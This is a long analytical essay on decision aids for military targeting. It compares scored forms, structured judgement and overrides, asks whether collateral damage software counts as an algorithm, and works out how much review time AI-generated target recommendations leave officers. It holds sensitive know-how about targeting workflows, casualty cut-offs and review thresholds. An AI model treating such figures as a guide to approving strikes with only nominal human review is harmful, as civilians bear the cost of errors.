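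Some mistakes in an attack are worse than others. If a commander regards striking a false target as nine times as bad as sending back a genuine one, accepting one of these files has an expected loss of 1.8 (a 0.2 chance of a false target times 9), while sending it back has an expected loss of 0.8. The best rule is then to send back all 100. The number nine is a value judgement, and whoever sets a pass mark makes a similar one, knowingly or not. Courts face the same choice. Thomas Douglas, Davies and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic risk assessment tools in criminal justice* that false alarms matter more when a score could keep someone locked up after a completed sentence than when it informs a parole decision.

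Meehl knew that a table can miss the decisive fact. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table. The guards' offer to surrender is the same kind of fact. But when clinicians felt that a case was different, Meehl wanted someone to count how often they were right, and to ignore them if the table did better. In his words, "always the actuary will have the final word." Recht disagrees, partly because people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average.

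### Rating factors without adding them up

Structured professional judgement keeps the fixed list of factors but doesn't use a formula to combine them. Its best-known instrument is the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20), which Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* describes as a set of professional guidelines for assessing and managing violence risk. Clinicians use it in prisons, psychiatric hospitals and the community. Its 20 factors cover a person's history, present condition and likely future circumstances.

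On the *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20*, by Kevin Douglas, Hart and colleagues (2013), the assessor rates each factor twice, once for whether it is present (no, possibly or partially, or yes) and once for whether its relevance to this person's risk is low, moderate or high. After working through the factors, the assessor gives an overall rating of low, moderate or high.

That rating reflects how relevant the factors are, how they interact and how well supervision or treatment is likely to manage them, as *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* explains. It isn't a sum, so two patients with the same ten factors present can receive different ratings. For example, one patient may have been violent only after stopping his medication, which a nurse now gives him by injection, while the other has been violent in many situations and refuses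 all contact with staff. An assessor could reasonably rate the first as moderate and the second as high.

The distinction between presence and relevance would be useful in targeting too. A three-week-old image hardly matters in a file on a runway, but it may be the most serious flaw in a file on a house. A points system needs a separate scale for each type of target to capture this difference. An officer can rate relevance in a few seconds, and the log will record that judgment.

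The HCR-20 has been studied extensively, but it is still hard to establish how well the final judgement predicts violence. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* reviewed 191 studies of Version 2 and found that 92 per cent relied on scores obtained by adding up the items, which is not how clinicians are meant to use the instrument. None of the 21 studies of Version 3 examined either planning for possible scenarios or managing the risk, which are two of that version's seven steps.

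In 2009 Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled 118 samples of sexual offenders to compare all three approaches. Actuarial instruments predicted reoffending best, followed by structured professional judgement and then unaided professional judgement, as Meehl would have expected. This suggests that a fixed list helps even without a formula, but that when there is an outcome to predict, letting a person weigh the items is still somewhat less accurate than using a formula.

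Assessors can agree well on the final judgement while agreeing less on the factors behind it. Palo Alto University's *Introduction to the Special Issue of the HCR-20 Version 3* describes a test in which five psychologists, new to the method, rated the same 30 cases after a two-day workshop. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in ratings comes from real differences between cases. It was 0.86 for the overall rating, but the averages for the three groups of factors were only 0.65 to 0.73. Five people from one workshop may agree more than colleagues who trained in different places.

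Disagreement over individual factors also affects scored instruments. If two officers differ by one point on one item, one officer's file can total 7 and go forward while the other's totals 6 and goes back. The formula guarantees the same result only for the same answers. Clear descriptions of what earns each score probably improve consistency as much as the arithmetic does. More detailed scales may also help. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3 risk factors* (Freestone, 2026), a field study of 225 offenders, reports that more detailed ratings of presence were at least as internally consistent as the standard ones, meaning that the items correlated with one another at least as strongly.

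### When people overrule the score

*Better Decisions for Children* gathers mostly discouraging evidence on the compromise of calculating a score and letting a professional change it. Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent found that a common instrument for assessing offenders predicted reoffending less accurately after practitioners changed its classification, usually upwards. Johnson found that predictions were no better than chance where practitioners had altered the result of the California Family Risk Assessment, which rates the risk to children. Overrides can also bring back the unequal treatment that a score was supposed to prevent. In another study, practitioners were 33 per cent more likely to raise the ratings of black offenders, which kept them in custody longer.

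Meehl's book contains an early hint of the same effect. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. When they knew the formula's prediction, their own predictions tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was borderline significant. Knowing the formula's prediction still helped the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

The child protection paper also cites a review by Jack Sawyer in which "predictive accuracy" was 20 per cent without any tool, 26 per cent when a tool guided only the collection of information, and 75 per cent when tools guided both collection and analysis. It fell to 50 per cent when professionals modified the result. These figures are probably the share of comparisons in which each method came out ahead. They can't be ordinary hit rates, because tossing a coin would get half of all yes-or-no predictions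 right. Even on that reading, they suggest that an aid loses much of the possible gain if it only helps reviewers gather better answers and leaves them to weigh those answers themselves.

There are reasons to be cautious about applying this to targeting. People tend to override a score in difficult cases, where the score itself may predict badly, so a fair test compares the original and altered ratings in the same cases. In one exception, practitioners improved predictions by lowering the ratings of certain sexual offenders. The paper suggests that practitioners willing to do this, when a mistake could end their careers, may have had a solid reason, such as the offender's terminal illness.

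If that explanation is right, an override deserves more trust when it goes against the pressure on the person making it. In a targeting cell that wants more approved targets, an officer who holds back a file with 10 points has probably noticed something, while one who sends forward a file with 6 points may be responding to the pressure. A unit could therefore let any reviewer stop a file that has passed but require new evidence and a second person before a failed file can go forward. In some units the pressure may run the other way. The rule will also lose some genuine targets, but that loss is usually easier to repair than a strike on the wrong building.

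### Delaying the overall judgement

People who weigh the answers themselves can still avoid some of the errors that Meehl found. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) propose the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a procedure for company boards and investors. The decision-makers first choose a handful of attributes that matter. They then have each one rated independently, on its own evidence. They discuss the decision as a whole only when all the ratings are on display, unless something has already ruled the option out. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman said one purpose was "to delay intuition".

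The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted success poorly. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the general impressions had. An intuitive prediction made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted best.

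For the compound, the imagery analyst would rate how clearly the pictures show military use, the linguist would rate the intercepted call, and a third person would rate the evidence on civilians, all without seeing each other's ratings. The officer would go through the ratings one at a time before asking whether the file should go forward. This prevents a striking picture of a truck from making an ordinary phone call sound sinister, but it does not help if all three people rely on the same outdated database.

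Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the ratings fixed weights. They say executives reject such schemes because weights leave no room for intuition or for interactions between the criteria. They also advise assessing make-or-break items, their equivalent of gate questions, first. They offer little direct evidence that the whole procedure improves decisions. A venture capital firm that adopted it believed the procedure had saved time and led to several better investments, but measurable effects would take years to appear.

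The army result suggests adding a step to the protocol. The system could calculate a total from the separate ratings but show it only after the officer has recorded an overall judgement. If the two differed, a second officer would review the file; otherwise it would move on. This would use both the combined ratings and the officer's late intuition. It would also flag files like the one with four 2s and a 0, provided the officer had noticed the problem that the total hides. Nobody appears to have tested this for targeting.

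### What carries over to targeting

Recht lists four conditions behind Meehl's finding: there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, people judge success on average, and the future resembles the past. Parole fits fairly well, because a released prisoner either reoffends or does not, and parole boards see thousands of cases. But Meehl noted in 1954 that almost all his studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness, and he thought it too early to generalise broadly.

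Whether a compound contained weapons is a question of this kind, at least in principle. Troops may search the ruins later, or analysts may see munitions explode after the first blast. But forces learn the answer mainly for the buildings they attack. If officers send back 300 files and nobody follows them up, the unit won't know how many of those buildings held weapons, so it can't tell how well its pass mark works. It could get some of the missing answers by continuing to watch a sample of the rejected buildings.

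Opponents also adapt to targeting scores. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy within a few years simply because populations change. A targeting score could lose accuracy in weeks, because fighters who learn that a truck in the yard attracts attention will park it elsewhere. Even in criminal justice, where nobody is deliberately defeating the formula on that scale, most tools have never been tested outside the sample used to build them, according to Thomas Douglas and colleagues.

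Proportionality judgments fail a more basic condition because they can't be scored against an outcome. After a strike, investigators may establish that six civilians died and that a rocket store burned, but nothing that happens later can show whether six deaths were excessive for that store. Meehl challenged clinicians who felt that a case was different to count how often that feeling proved right, but no one can make that count for proportionality. A formula trained on commanders' past decisions might predict well what a commander would decide, but it would also repeat any carelessness in those decisions.

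This means that nobody can show that a formula judges proportionality better or worse than commanders do, not that commanders judge it accurately. Some parts of the judgement can be checked against outcomes. A unit can compare the casualties it expected with those that occurred, and check whether destroying the store reduced rocket fire. Only the final weighing of the casualties against the reduction in rocket fire has to rest on reasons alone.

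### Which questions a rule can settle

A rule works where a record or a number gives the answer and someone with authority has already decided what should follow from it.

| Question | How to settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Is the location on the no-strike list? | Rule: a match stops the file | The list gives the answer |
| Is the newest image within the age limit? | Rule: an older image sends the file back | The commander has set the limit and the image has a date |
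| Does a source independent of the system confirm military use? | Rule if the officer names no source; otherwise judgement | An empty box is easy to see, but shared origins are not |
| Does the evidence show military use now? | Judgement, with a score as a cross-check | The question has a true answer, so later evidence can test both |
| Which level of command must decide? | Rule: an estimate above a set number goes higher | Senior officials have chosen the number in advance |
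| Can the attack wait for better information? | Judgement | The answer depends on circumstances that no list can fully cover |
| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | The commander's judgement, with written reasons | The law gives no formula and no outcome can settle it |

Each rule here can stop a file, send it back or pass it to someone more senior, but none can approve an attack. A rule that could safely approve an attack would need an item for every fact that might make the attack wrong, including an offer of surrender that arrived an hour ago. A rule that only stops files can be far less complete, because a person still has to look at every file that gets through. The compound's file would stop at the third question because verification is missing, and the officer would not need to decide how many points a truck in the yard is worth.

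## Deciding whether the aid itself counts as an algorithm

A form that stops the walled compound's file because one box is empty applies a rule, much as a program would. If the form were software, people would expect someone to test it and report its error rate. Whether a paper form should be held to the same standard depends partly on what counts as an algorithm. The US military has already debated whether its collateral damage methodology, the procedure built on the five basic questions, counts as one.

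### The dispute over the collateral damage methodology

In January 2021, US Central Command told Defense Daily that neither the Joint Chiefs' instruction nor the methodology in it "is an algorithm or computer program". The command described the methodology as "a deliberate process employed by trained analysts". It added that analysts may use software to apply the methodology, but the software cannot produce an estimate without their direct input.

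The best-known program at the time was DCiDE, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool. Central Command presented it as one of several tools that analysts might use, but according to a 2019 Air Force document, the joint community had made it mandatory for analysing collateral damage from kinetic weapons, such as bombs and missiles. If so, analysts were in practice using a program to carry out a written procedure. The Pentagon later absorbed DCiDE into a newer tool, which it said made the process more streamlined and automated.

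The critics cared more about accuracy than about the label. Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA, co-wrote a 2018 study which found that nobody had ever calibrated the formal process by checking its predictions against the results of real strikes. A Joint Staff study had recommended this in 2010. The 2018 study noted that the estimates could err in either direction. If they are too high, commanders forgo lawful strikes, and if they are too low, strikes kill more civilians than expected. Lewis told Defense Daily that the estimates were systematically too low for strikes on buildings.

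According to Defense Daily, Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard replied later in 2021 that it was generally not practical to isolate one tool's effect on civilian casualties statistically, since casualties also depend on the adversary's conduct and the circumstances of each operation. Lewis strongly disagreed. The two men seem to have been answering different questions. Howard is right that it is hard to learn whether the software reduces deaths, because a researcher must know what would have happened without it. But investigators mainly have to count the dead to learn whether about four people usually die when the estimate is four.

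They seldom did so, according to Marc Garlasco, a military adviser at the Dutch organisation PAX who once worked on American targeting. He said ground investigations had stopped in 2015, so nobody compared anticipated deaths with actual ones. He had carried out such investigations for the United Nations in dangerous places and thought the Pentagon could do the same.

Even a full count would need careful reading. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Planners had not made even an informal estimate just before the strike, because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier surveillance had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Counting this as a wrong estimate would blame the methodology when planners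 had skipped it. John Emery, a critic of calculated killing who has written about "algorithmic assassinations", blamed the military for not making the estimate.

### Three meanings of "algorithm"

Central Command's denial is true or false depending on what the word means.

In its loosest sense, an algorithm is any finite step-by-step procedure, which includes both the five basic questions and a recipe. Computer scientists usually use a stricter definition. Donald Knuth, who wrote a standard work on the subject, requires every step to be precise enough for a computer to follow, which excludes recipes that only a trained cook would understand. A process for "trained analysts" seems closer to such a recipe than to an algorithm in Knuth's sense.

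"Algorithm" can also mean a fixed rule that yields the result. This is mechanical combination, whether a person or a computer does the adding. In everyday speech, an algorithm is software. Central Command probably meant this, since it mentioned algorithms and computer programs together.

| Aid | Step-by-step procedure? | Fixed rule that yields the result? | Software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper checklist | Yes | Only where a rule says what follows from each answer | No |
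| Scored form | Yes | Yes, once someone has chosen the scores | Only if a computer adds them up |
| Reasoned question set | Yes in the loose sense, no in Knuth's | No, apart from any gate questions | No, and a screen that merely stores the answers changes little |
| Collateral damage methodology | Yes in the loose sense | In part | The instruction is not, but DCiDE is |

The denial holds for the instruction as a document, but it is weakest where the methodology works as a fixed rule. Once an analyst has settled the type of building, the time of day and the weapon, the tables produce a casualty estimate with little room for interpretation. Judgement is needed to decide what the building is and, at the end, whether the harm is excessive.

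The table also shows why the everyday meaning is a poor guide to risk. Moving a scored form from paper to a spreadsheet turns it into software without changing its results, and putting a question set on a screen does the same but still leaves the reasoning to the officer.

### Whether to treat an aid like an algorithm

One argument for counting the aid as an algorithm is that a list can determine what people notice. If no item covers who is inside the target, one busy officer after another may never think about it. Officers also repeat any mistake in a fixed list or table each time they use it. Suppose a table gives four as the number of people who sleep in an ordinary house, but displaced relatives have since raised the true figure to ten. Officers who use the table will be six people short at every house, whereas officers who guessed for themselves would make different errors, and some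 would guess too high.

Garlasco has described a similar problem from his work on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said staff relied on historical census figures, which built a bias into their models. An analyst can't find such an error by rereading one file, because the arithmetic in it is correct. The analyst has to compare many estimates with many outcomes. This is why people ask for tests, disclosure and outside review of software, and the same reason applies to a printed table. Disclosure may have to be limited to an inspector or a parliamentary committee, since an enemy who knew the exact pass mark could arrange to stay below it.

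Those who object to calling the aid an algorithm can point out that a form does nothing until somebody interprets it. Two officers may read "military use" differently, so a test of the form also tests the people who filled it in. A completed form does not relieve a commander of responsibility for an unlawful attack, but calling it an algorithm might suggest that it does. The label might also encourage officers to use the form mechanically. An officer who thinks the form makes the decision has less reason to mention that guards at the target have offered to surrender. If every written list needed the same approval as software, units might stop writing lists and go back to habits that nobody can inspect.

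These are good reasons to keep the word out of training, but none of them shows that an untested form is safe. A designer can avoid the argument by classifying each item instead of the whole aid. If an item calculates something, such as the number of people in a house, its results should be compared with what investigators later find. If an item calls for judgement, such as whether the images of the compound show military use, several officers can answer it independently, using the same file. If they disagree widely, the wording or the training needs work.

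### The casualty cut-off value and Dorsey's objection

A number can also affect a judgement it was never meant to determine. The casualty cut-off value may have done so when it was used to decide which strikes needed a higher command's approval.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traced its origin for Defense Daily to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. The operators of a Predator drone had identified a man as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a Central Command lawyer blocked the strike because four unidentified people stood near him. Gersten, who ran the drone cell, was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten said this was mainly to answer lawyers and others who questioned commanders' authority. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration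 it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016.

Howard said that the Pentagon dropped the value in 2018 because it was neither effective nor useful. Gersten's experience also casts some doubt on Sarah Holewinski's view that the value forced a discussion about civilian deaths. He said that whenever he phoned General Lloyd Austin during the campaign against Islamic State to ask for a higher number, Austin told him to do what he thought best. But those calls don't show how many strikes officers redesigned or dropped to avoid calling. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. Garlasco was not persuaded, because a limit on expected deaths is only as good as the estimate compared with it. In the example of the undercounted houses, a cut-off of five would let the local commander approve every strike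 on a single house, although each would probably kill ten people.

Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, objects more fundamentally that the cut-off value tries to quantify proportionality, a qualitative judgement that commanders must make case by case. Once a number exists, she argues, it becomes the benchmark for acceptable harm. Commanders may also anchor on an early casualty estimate and adjust it too little when they get new information. AI systems add to the problem by rapidly producing many estimates from past strikes and presenting them as optimised results, which discourages people from questioning them. Commanders who keep accepting such results may lose the skill of judging proportionality themselves, and it eventually becomes a calculation that a person rubber-stamps. Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in a long trend towards quantification in warfare, and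 she accepts that the tools can also help protect civilians.

Gersten's account gives her some support. He describes the thinking behind the number as follows. If a general had a limit of six and saw four people near the target, he could go ahead, and the lawyers would have to stand down. Gersten also said that the number was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Officially, such figures determined only who had to decide, but together they look very much like a list of how many civilian deaths each kind of target was worth.

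The strongest reply is that a rule about who decides does not settle how to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. A commander with a cut-off of five must still refuse a strike that would kill two civilians for almost no advantage. Without numbers, a commander who expects "a few" deaths is still estimating a quantity, but nobody can check the estimate afterwards. Dorsey herself wants the results of each strike to inform later judgements of proportionality, which is hard without a record of what people expected. A confident remark from a senior colleague can also anchor a commander's judgement, just as a number can.

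This reply answers the claim that any number drives out judgement, but it is less effective against the use Gersten describes, in which people used the number to end an argument. A form can make that use harder if the commander has to give written reasons even when the estimate is below the cut-off, so that being below it never counts as a reason in itself.

### Rules written by people under the EU's AI Act

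The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. Police and border agencies have to apply this definition, but a targeting unit does not, because the Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The attempt to explain the definition shows how hard it is to separate AI from ordinary rules.

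A paper checklist is not an AI system under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (finalized July 2025), because an AI system must run on a machine. A scored form in a spreadsheet is probably not one either. The Commission excludes "basic data processing", in which a program only follows fixed rules that people wrote, and very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

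The Commission does count expert systems as AI. These programs draw conclusions from facts and rules supplied by human specialists, and its example is early software for medical diagnosis. Yet the same document later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also excludes a chess program that evaluates positions with fixed rules, although it lists search methods among the techniques that make something AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) had criticized the February draft for examples that lacked an obvious logic and magnified the Act's own contradictions about rules written by people. The July text does not seem to have fixed these problems.

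Suppose a border agency programs its review form to return any file whose newest document is over a year old. That is basic data processing. If the agency adds 300 more rules, and the program chains them together to recommend outcomes that nobody wrote down in advance, the form begins to resemble an expert system. The guidelines set no point at which one becomes the other. They call for assessing each system on its own features, and they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

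In the American dispute, Central Command stressed that its software needs direct input from analysts, but under the guidelines a program that depends on manual input can still have the required independence if it generates the output itself. A tool like DCiDE would have a better chance of falling outside the definition if all it did was apply fixed tables. An on-screen set of questions would fall inside the definition once somebody added a language model to draft the officer's answers.

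### Definitions that include simple scoring tools

Some governments define algorithms more broadly. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, and it names rules-based systems and regression among the techniques. A spreadsheet that totals points about a visa applicant could therefore count, though the EU would probably treat it as basic data processing. If it does count, the department that uses it has to assess its likely impact and publish the result. A 2018 New York City law that set up a task force on the subject also covered computerised algorithms that help officials make decisions, whether or not they involve machine learning.

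Both definitions suit decision aids better than the EU's because they are based on a tool's effect on a decision rather than its sophistication. But they cover only tools that run on a computer. An official who adds up the same five scores by hand gets the same total and, on the usual reading, doesn't have to carry out an assessment. This limit is convenient for legislators who don't want to regulate every government form, but designers have no reason to adopt it.

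European data protection law offers another test. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even with a person at the end of the process. By the same reasoning, a scored form whose result officers nearly always follow in effect determines the decision, regardless of any statement on the form about human judgement.

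### Weapons reviews

For armed forces, the label matters most under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires parties to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The treaty does not define those terms. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries conduct such reviews, although more than 170 have joined the treaty. The United States has not joined and denies that Article 36 binds it as customary law, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

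It is unsettled whether this duty covers software that only recommends targets. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, discuss four criteria that the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has proposed for deciding. She asks whether the system could make it harder for a state to obey the law of war, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it supplies intelligence that people can act on instead of just displaying information, and whether its users intend it to contribute to effects on the battlefield. A system that proposed the compound as a target would need a review under these criteria. The blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross carried a similar argument for reviewing "technologies of warfare" and not only weapons (ICRC, 2022).

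Trabucco and Larsen reply that Klonowska overlooks the testing armed forces already do when they buy software, and that this testing could address many of her concerns. They concede that it may not examine compliance with the law of war as closely as an Article 36 review would, and suggest adding a legal review designed for AI that is not a weapon. That seems sensible, though outsiders would struggle to judge how well it worked because much of the buying process is closed to the public.

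Klonowska's criteria can be applied to paper forms, although they were not written for them. A reasoned question set may be integral to the decision, and a bad one could lead officers to overlook civilians. But it supplies no intelligence, and its purpose is to stop unsound attacks. A scored form comes closer to meeting the criteria, because the commander uses its total to decide whether to take the file further. Collateral damage software comes closer still, because commanders act on the figures it produces. Of the three, only the software seems a plausible candidate for its own review.

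The form can still matter a great deal to the review of the system it checks. Buchan explains that a state can attach conditions to a system's use as well as approve or ban it. Lawyers might clear a targeting system on condition that an officer verifies every recommendation against evidence that the system did not use. The force then meets that condition through the form. If a unit under pressure later shortens the form and drops the question about independent evidence, the safeguard the lawyers approved no longer exists, and they should review the system again even though its software has not changed.

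## Fitting the review to the time available

Units usually drop the question about independent evidence when files arrive faster than officers can read them. The time an officer can give each recommendation depends on how many recommendations come in and how many people review them. A designer should estimate that time before writing any questions.

### The arithmetic of 1,000 recommendations

Suppose software sends a headquarters 1,000 recommendations a day, and one person reviews each of them.

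| Time per recommendation | Reviewer-hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 90 seconds | 25 | 3.1 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 31 |

Press sources reported a review time of 20 seconds for Lavender, and the scenario behind the Australian legal officer's script sets a limit of 90 seconds. The 15-minute figure is an assumption, roughly the time an officer might need to open the images of the walled compound and check one independent source. The table also assumes that reviewers take no breaks. If each person manages six hours of actual reviewing per shift, the workload in the last row requires 42 reviewers, or twice as many if two people review every file.

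Suppose a headquarters has only ten reviewers, who together have 80 hours to review 1,000 files. That allows 4.8 minutes per file, or 58 seconds for each of five questions. After a bad strike, someone adds ten more questions but no more reviewers, which makes the form look more thorough but leaves only 19 seconds per question. If the reviewers insist on 15 minutes per file, they finish 320 and leave 680 in the queue. If the commander refuses to accept that backlog, they will rush through the files and tick the boxes without careful review.

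American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) calculates that the first day's pace left about 86 seconds per targeting decision.

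That figure is a day divided by 1,000, so it is the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent looking at a file. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent almost 29 minutes on each target. Planners had probably also prepared many of the first day's targets before the war began. But the figure leaves out recommendations that reviewers rejected, which also take time to review.

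*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In exercises with Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If those 20 people spent the whole hour reviewing and split 1,000 recommendations equally, they would have 72 seconds for each. The comparison with 2003 concerns efficiency and doesn't show whether the smaller cell catches as many mistakes.

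Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs Maven, said that adding language models raised the number of targets from 1,000 a day to 5,000. Their claim appears in Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, which relays an extract from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The 5,000 figure is probably a capacity, since the Iran campaign took several days to reach 2,000 targets. At 15 minutes each, 5,000 recommendations would occupy 156 reviewers.

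### Saving time without losing the check

Staff can answer many questions days before the decision. Lawyers can settle which class of building counts as a military objective, and planners can compare the compound with the no-strike list and estimate who sleeps nearby. This mostly shifts work to an earlier stage without reducing it. If these questions take up 11 of the 15 minutes, the officer who decides needs only four minutes per file, or 67 hours for all 1,000, but someone still has to spend the other 183 hours. The total falls only when one answer applies to many files, as a legal ruling on a whole class does, but a mistake in that answer then affects many files too.

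Every answer prepared in advance needs an expiry time. "The building stores weapons" might remain valid for a week, and "the courtyard is empty" for a few minutes. When an answer expires, the question should reappear on the officer's form. According to the leaked accounts, the main database's entry for the school in Minab was an old answer that nobody had withdrawn.

At the moment of decision, the reviewer should recheck only the gate questions whose answers may have changed. In their 2015 methodology, for example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect positive identification during target development and again just before an attack. For the compound, the officer would check that this is the right building, that the enemy is using it now and that no civilians have come into view.

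A threshold can send the riskiest files to a second, more senior officer, whose time is also limited. If 5 per cent of 1,000 daily recommendations exceed the threshold and each takes 15 minutes to review, that officer has 12.5 hours of work a day. At 20 per cent, the work would take 50 hours, and one officer on an eight-hour shift would have less than two and a half minutes per file. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider how many senior officers are available. Expected casualties should not be the only trigger, because the estimate may be low for an attack on a school that everyone believes is a barracks. A file should also go to a senior officer when nobody can see part of the target or when an earlier answer has expired.

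The headquarters can also cap the number of files reviewed. Twenty reviewers with six useful hours apiece can spend 15 minutes on each of 480 files. The other 520 wait or lapse, so somebody has to choose which files to review. If the software selects its own top 480, reviewers never see the rest. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias because the alternatives never reach the person. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations or other targets. The commander could set the priorities, and a reviewer could regularly open a few files from below the cutoff.

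Finally, the form needs a "not enough time" option, and choosing it has to stop the attack. An officer who can only approve or reject has to record a shortage of time as a judgment about the target. Recording the shortage separately also shows headquarters how often it happens. If a third of files end this way, headquarters needs more reviewers or fewer recommendations. This option should be as easy to select as approval because, as Talbert points out, approval becomes the default when it takes one click and a challenge takes five.

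The rule can't cover every use of force. If a missile is heading for a ship, doing nothing may kill the crew, and Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed in missile defence or against drone swarms. Automated air defences work within narrow limits set in advance, so the careful review has to happen when people set those limits. Acting quickly still carries risks. In 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted automated threat classifications over contrary human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

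### One question set in two versions

The table gives an invented question set for the compound. The urgent version keeps every gate but is shorter because staff have already answered some of the questions.

| Subject | Deliberate version | Urgent version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | When must we decide, and what could we learn by then? | What do we lose by waiting an hour, and who says so? |
| Military use | What evidence from the past seven days, apart from the system's output and anything based on it, shows military use? Name each source, its date and its assessor. | What do you see now, or what has a named person reported today without relying on the system, that shows military use? Nothing: stop. |
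| No-strike list | Is there a match, and do recent images or public maps show a protected site that the list lacks? | Did someone check the location today? A match or no check: stop. |
| Civilians | Who lives, works or shelters here and nearby, by day and by night, and how do we know? | Who is in view, and which parts can't you see? |
| Less harmful options | Would another weapon, hour or method do? | Does the plan we chose earlier still fit what you see? No: send back. |
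| Harm and advantage | The commander reads the estimate and writes the reasons. | The commander says in one sentence why the harm isn't excessive, and someone records it. |
| Authority | Is the expected harm above the threshold? | Is it above the threshold, is part of the target hidden, or has an earlier answer expired? Yes: second authority. |
| Missing answers | Send back. | Record "not enough time" and stop. |

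The commander's single sentence adapts Talbert's proposal that the decision-maker must briefly explain why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If nobody can state the reason plainly, authorisation pauses. Talbert warns that the practice becomes a ritual if the unit treats it as paperwork.

The question about the deadline comes first because the deadline may be unfounded. Suppose the alert on the compound warns that the enemy will move the munitions by dusk. If the software inferred this from the same truck that led to the label, the deadline is no better supported than the label, and the officer has no independent reason to hurry. If a human source reports at noon that loading will begin at four, the officer has several hours and can use much of the deliberate version.

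### The American field estimate

The collateral damage methodology already saves time by starting with a coarse check and refining it only when necessary. At the first of its five levels, an analyst marks out a generous danger area around the target. If the area contains no people or objects that need protection, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the analyst goes on to a more refined level, which usually puts more restrictions on how the attack may take place. Only the fifth level estimates casualties. Analysts therefore spend little time on isolated targets and save the hard analysis for crowded ones.

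Even this can be too slow for a target that appears briefly, so the Joint Chiefs allow the spoken field version. A controller on the ground, an artillery observer or an aircrew makes the estimate with the same concepts and tables. They must often judge buildings and distances themselves, under fire or from a cockpit. The Joint Chiefs want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. The instruction acknowledges that the field version may increase the risk, but it doesn't estimate how much accuracy is lost.

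The field version usually omits the fourth level, the "refined analysis". This is sensible because it gives a hurried team fewer ways to turn a "high" estimate into a "low" one. Less time should lead to more refusals and more referrals to higher authority, but it doesn't if planners skip the estimate altogether, as they did before the 2017 strike in west Mosul.

Neither version accounts for secondary explosions, such as munitions that blow up inside the target, because the Joint Chiefs consider that damage impossible to predict consistently. The estimate for the compound is therefore least reliable if the label is right and the building holds weapons. An officer who believes the label should treat a "low" result with some suspicion.

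Henry argues in *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* that the methodology suits fixed targets in satellite images. In a fast strike, people have to judge timing and effects from a drone's live picture, which adds human error. Henry, an army captain, also doubts that forces in a large war could take the same care without weakening their own offensive. He hopes that AI will update the estimate in real time, so that strikes on fleeting targets can also get a full analysis. AI could speed up the calculation, but the result will still be wrong if the program starts with the wrong number of people in each house. For now the older method remains in use, and in August the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued a new syllabus for teaching it.

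### Checklists in simulated operating-room crises

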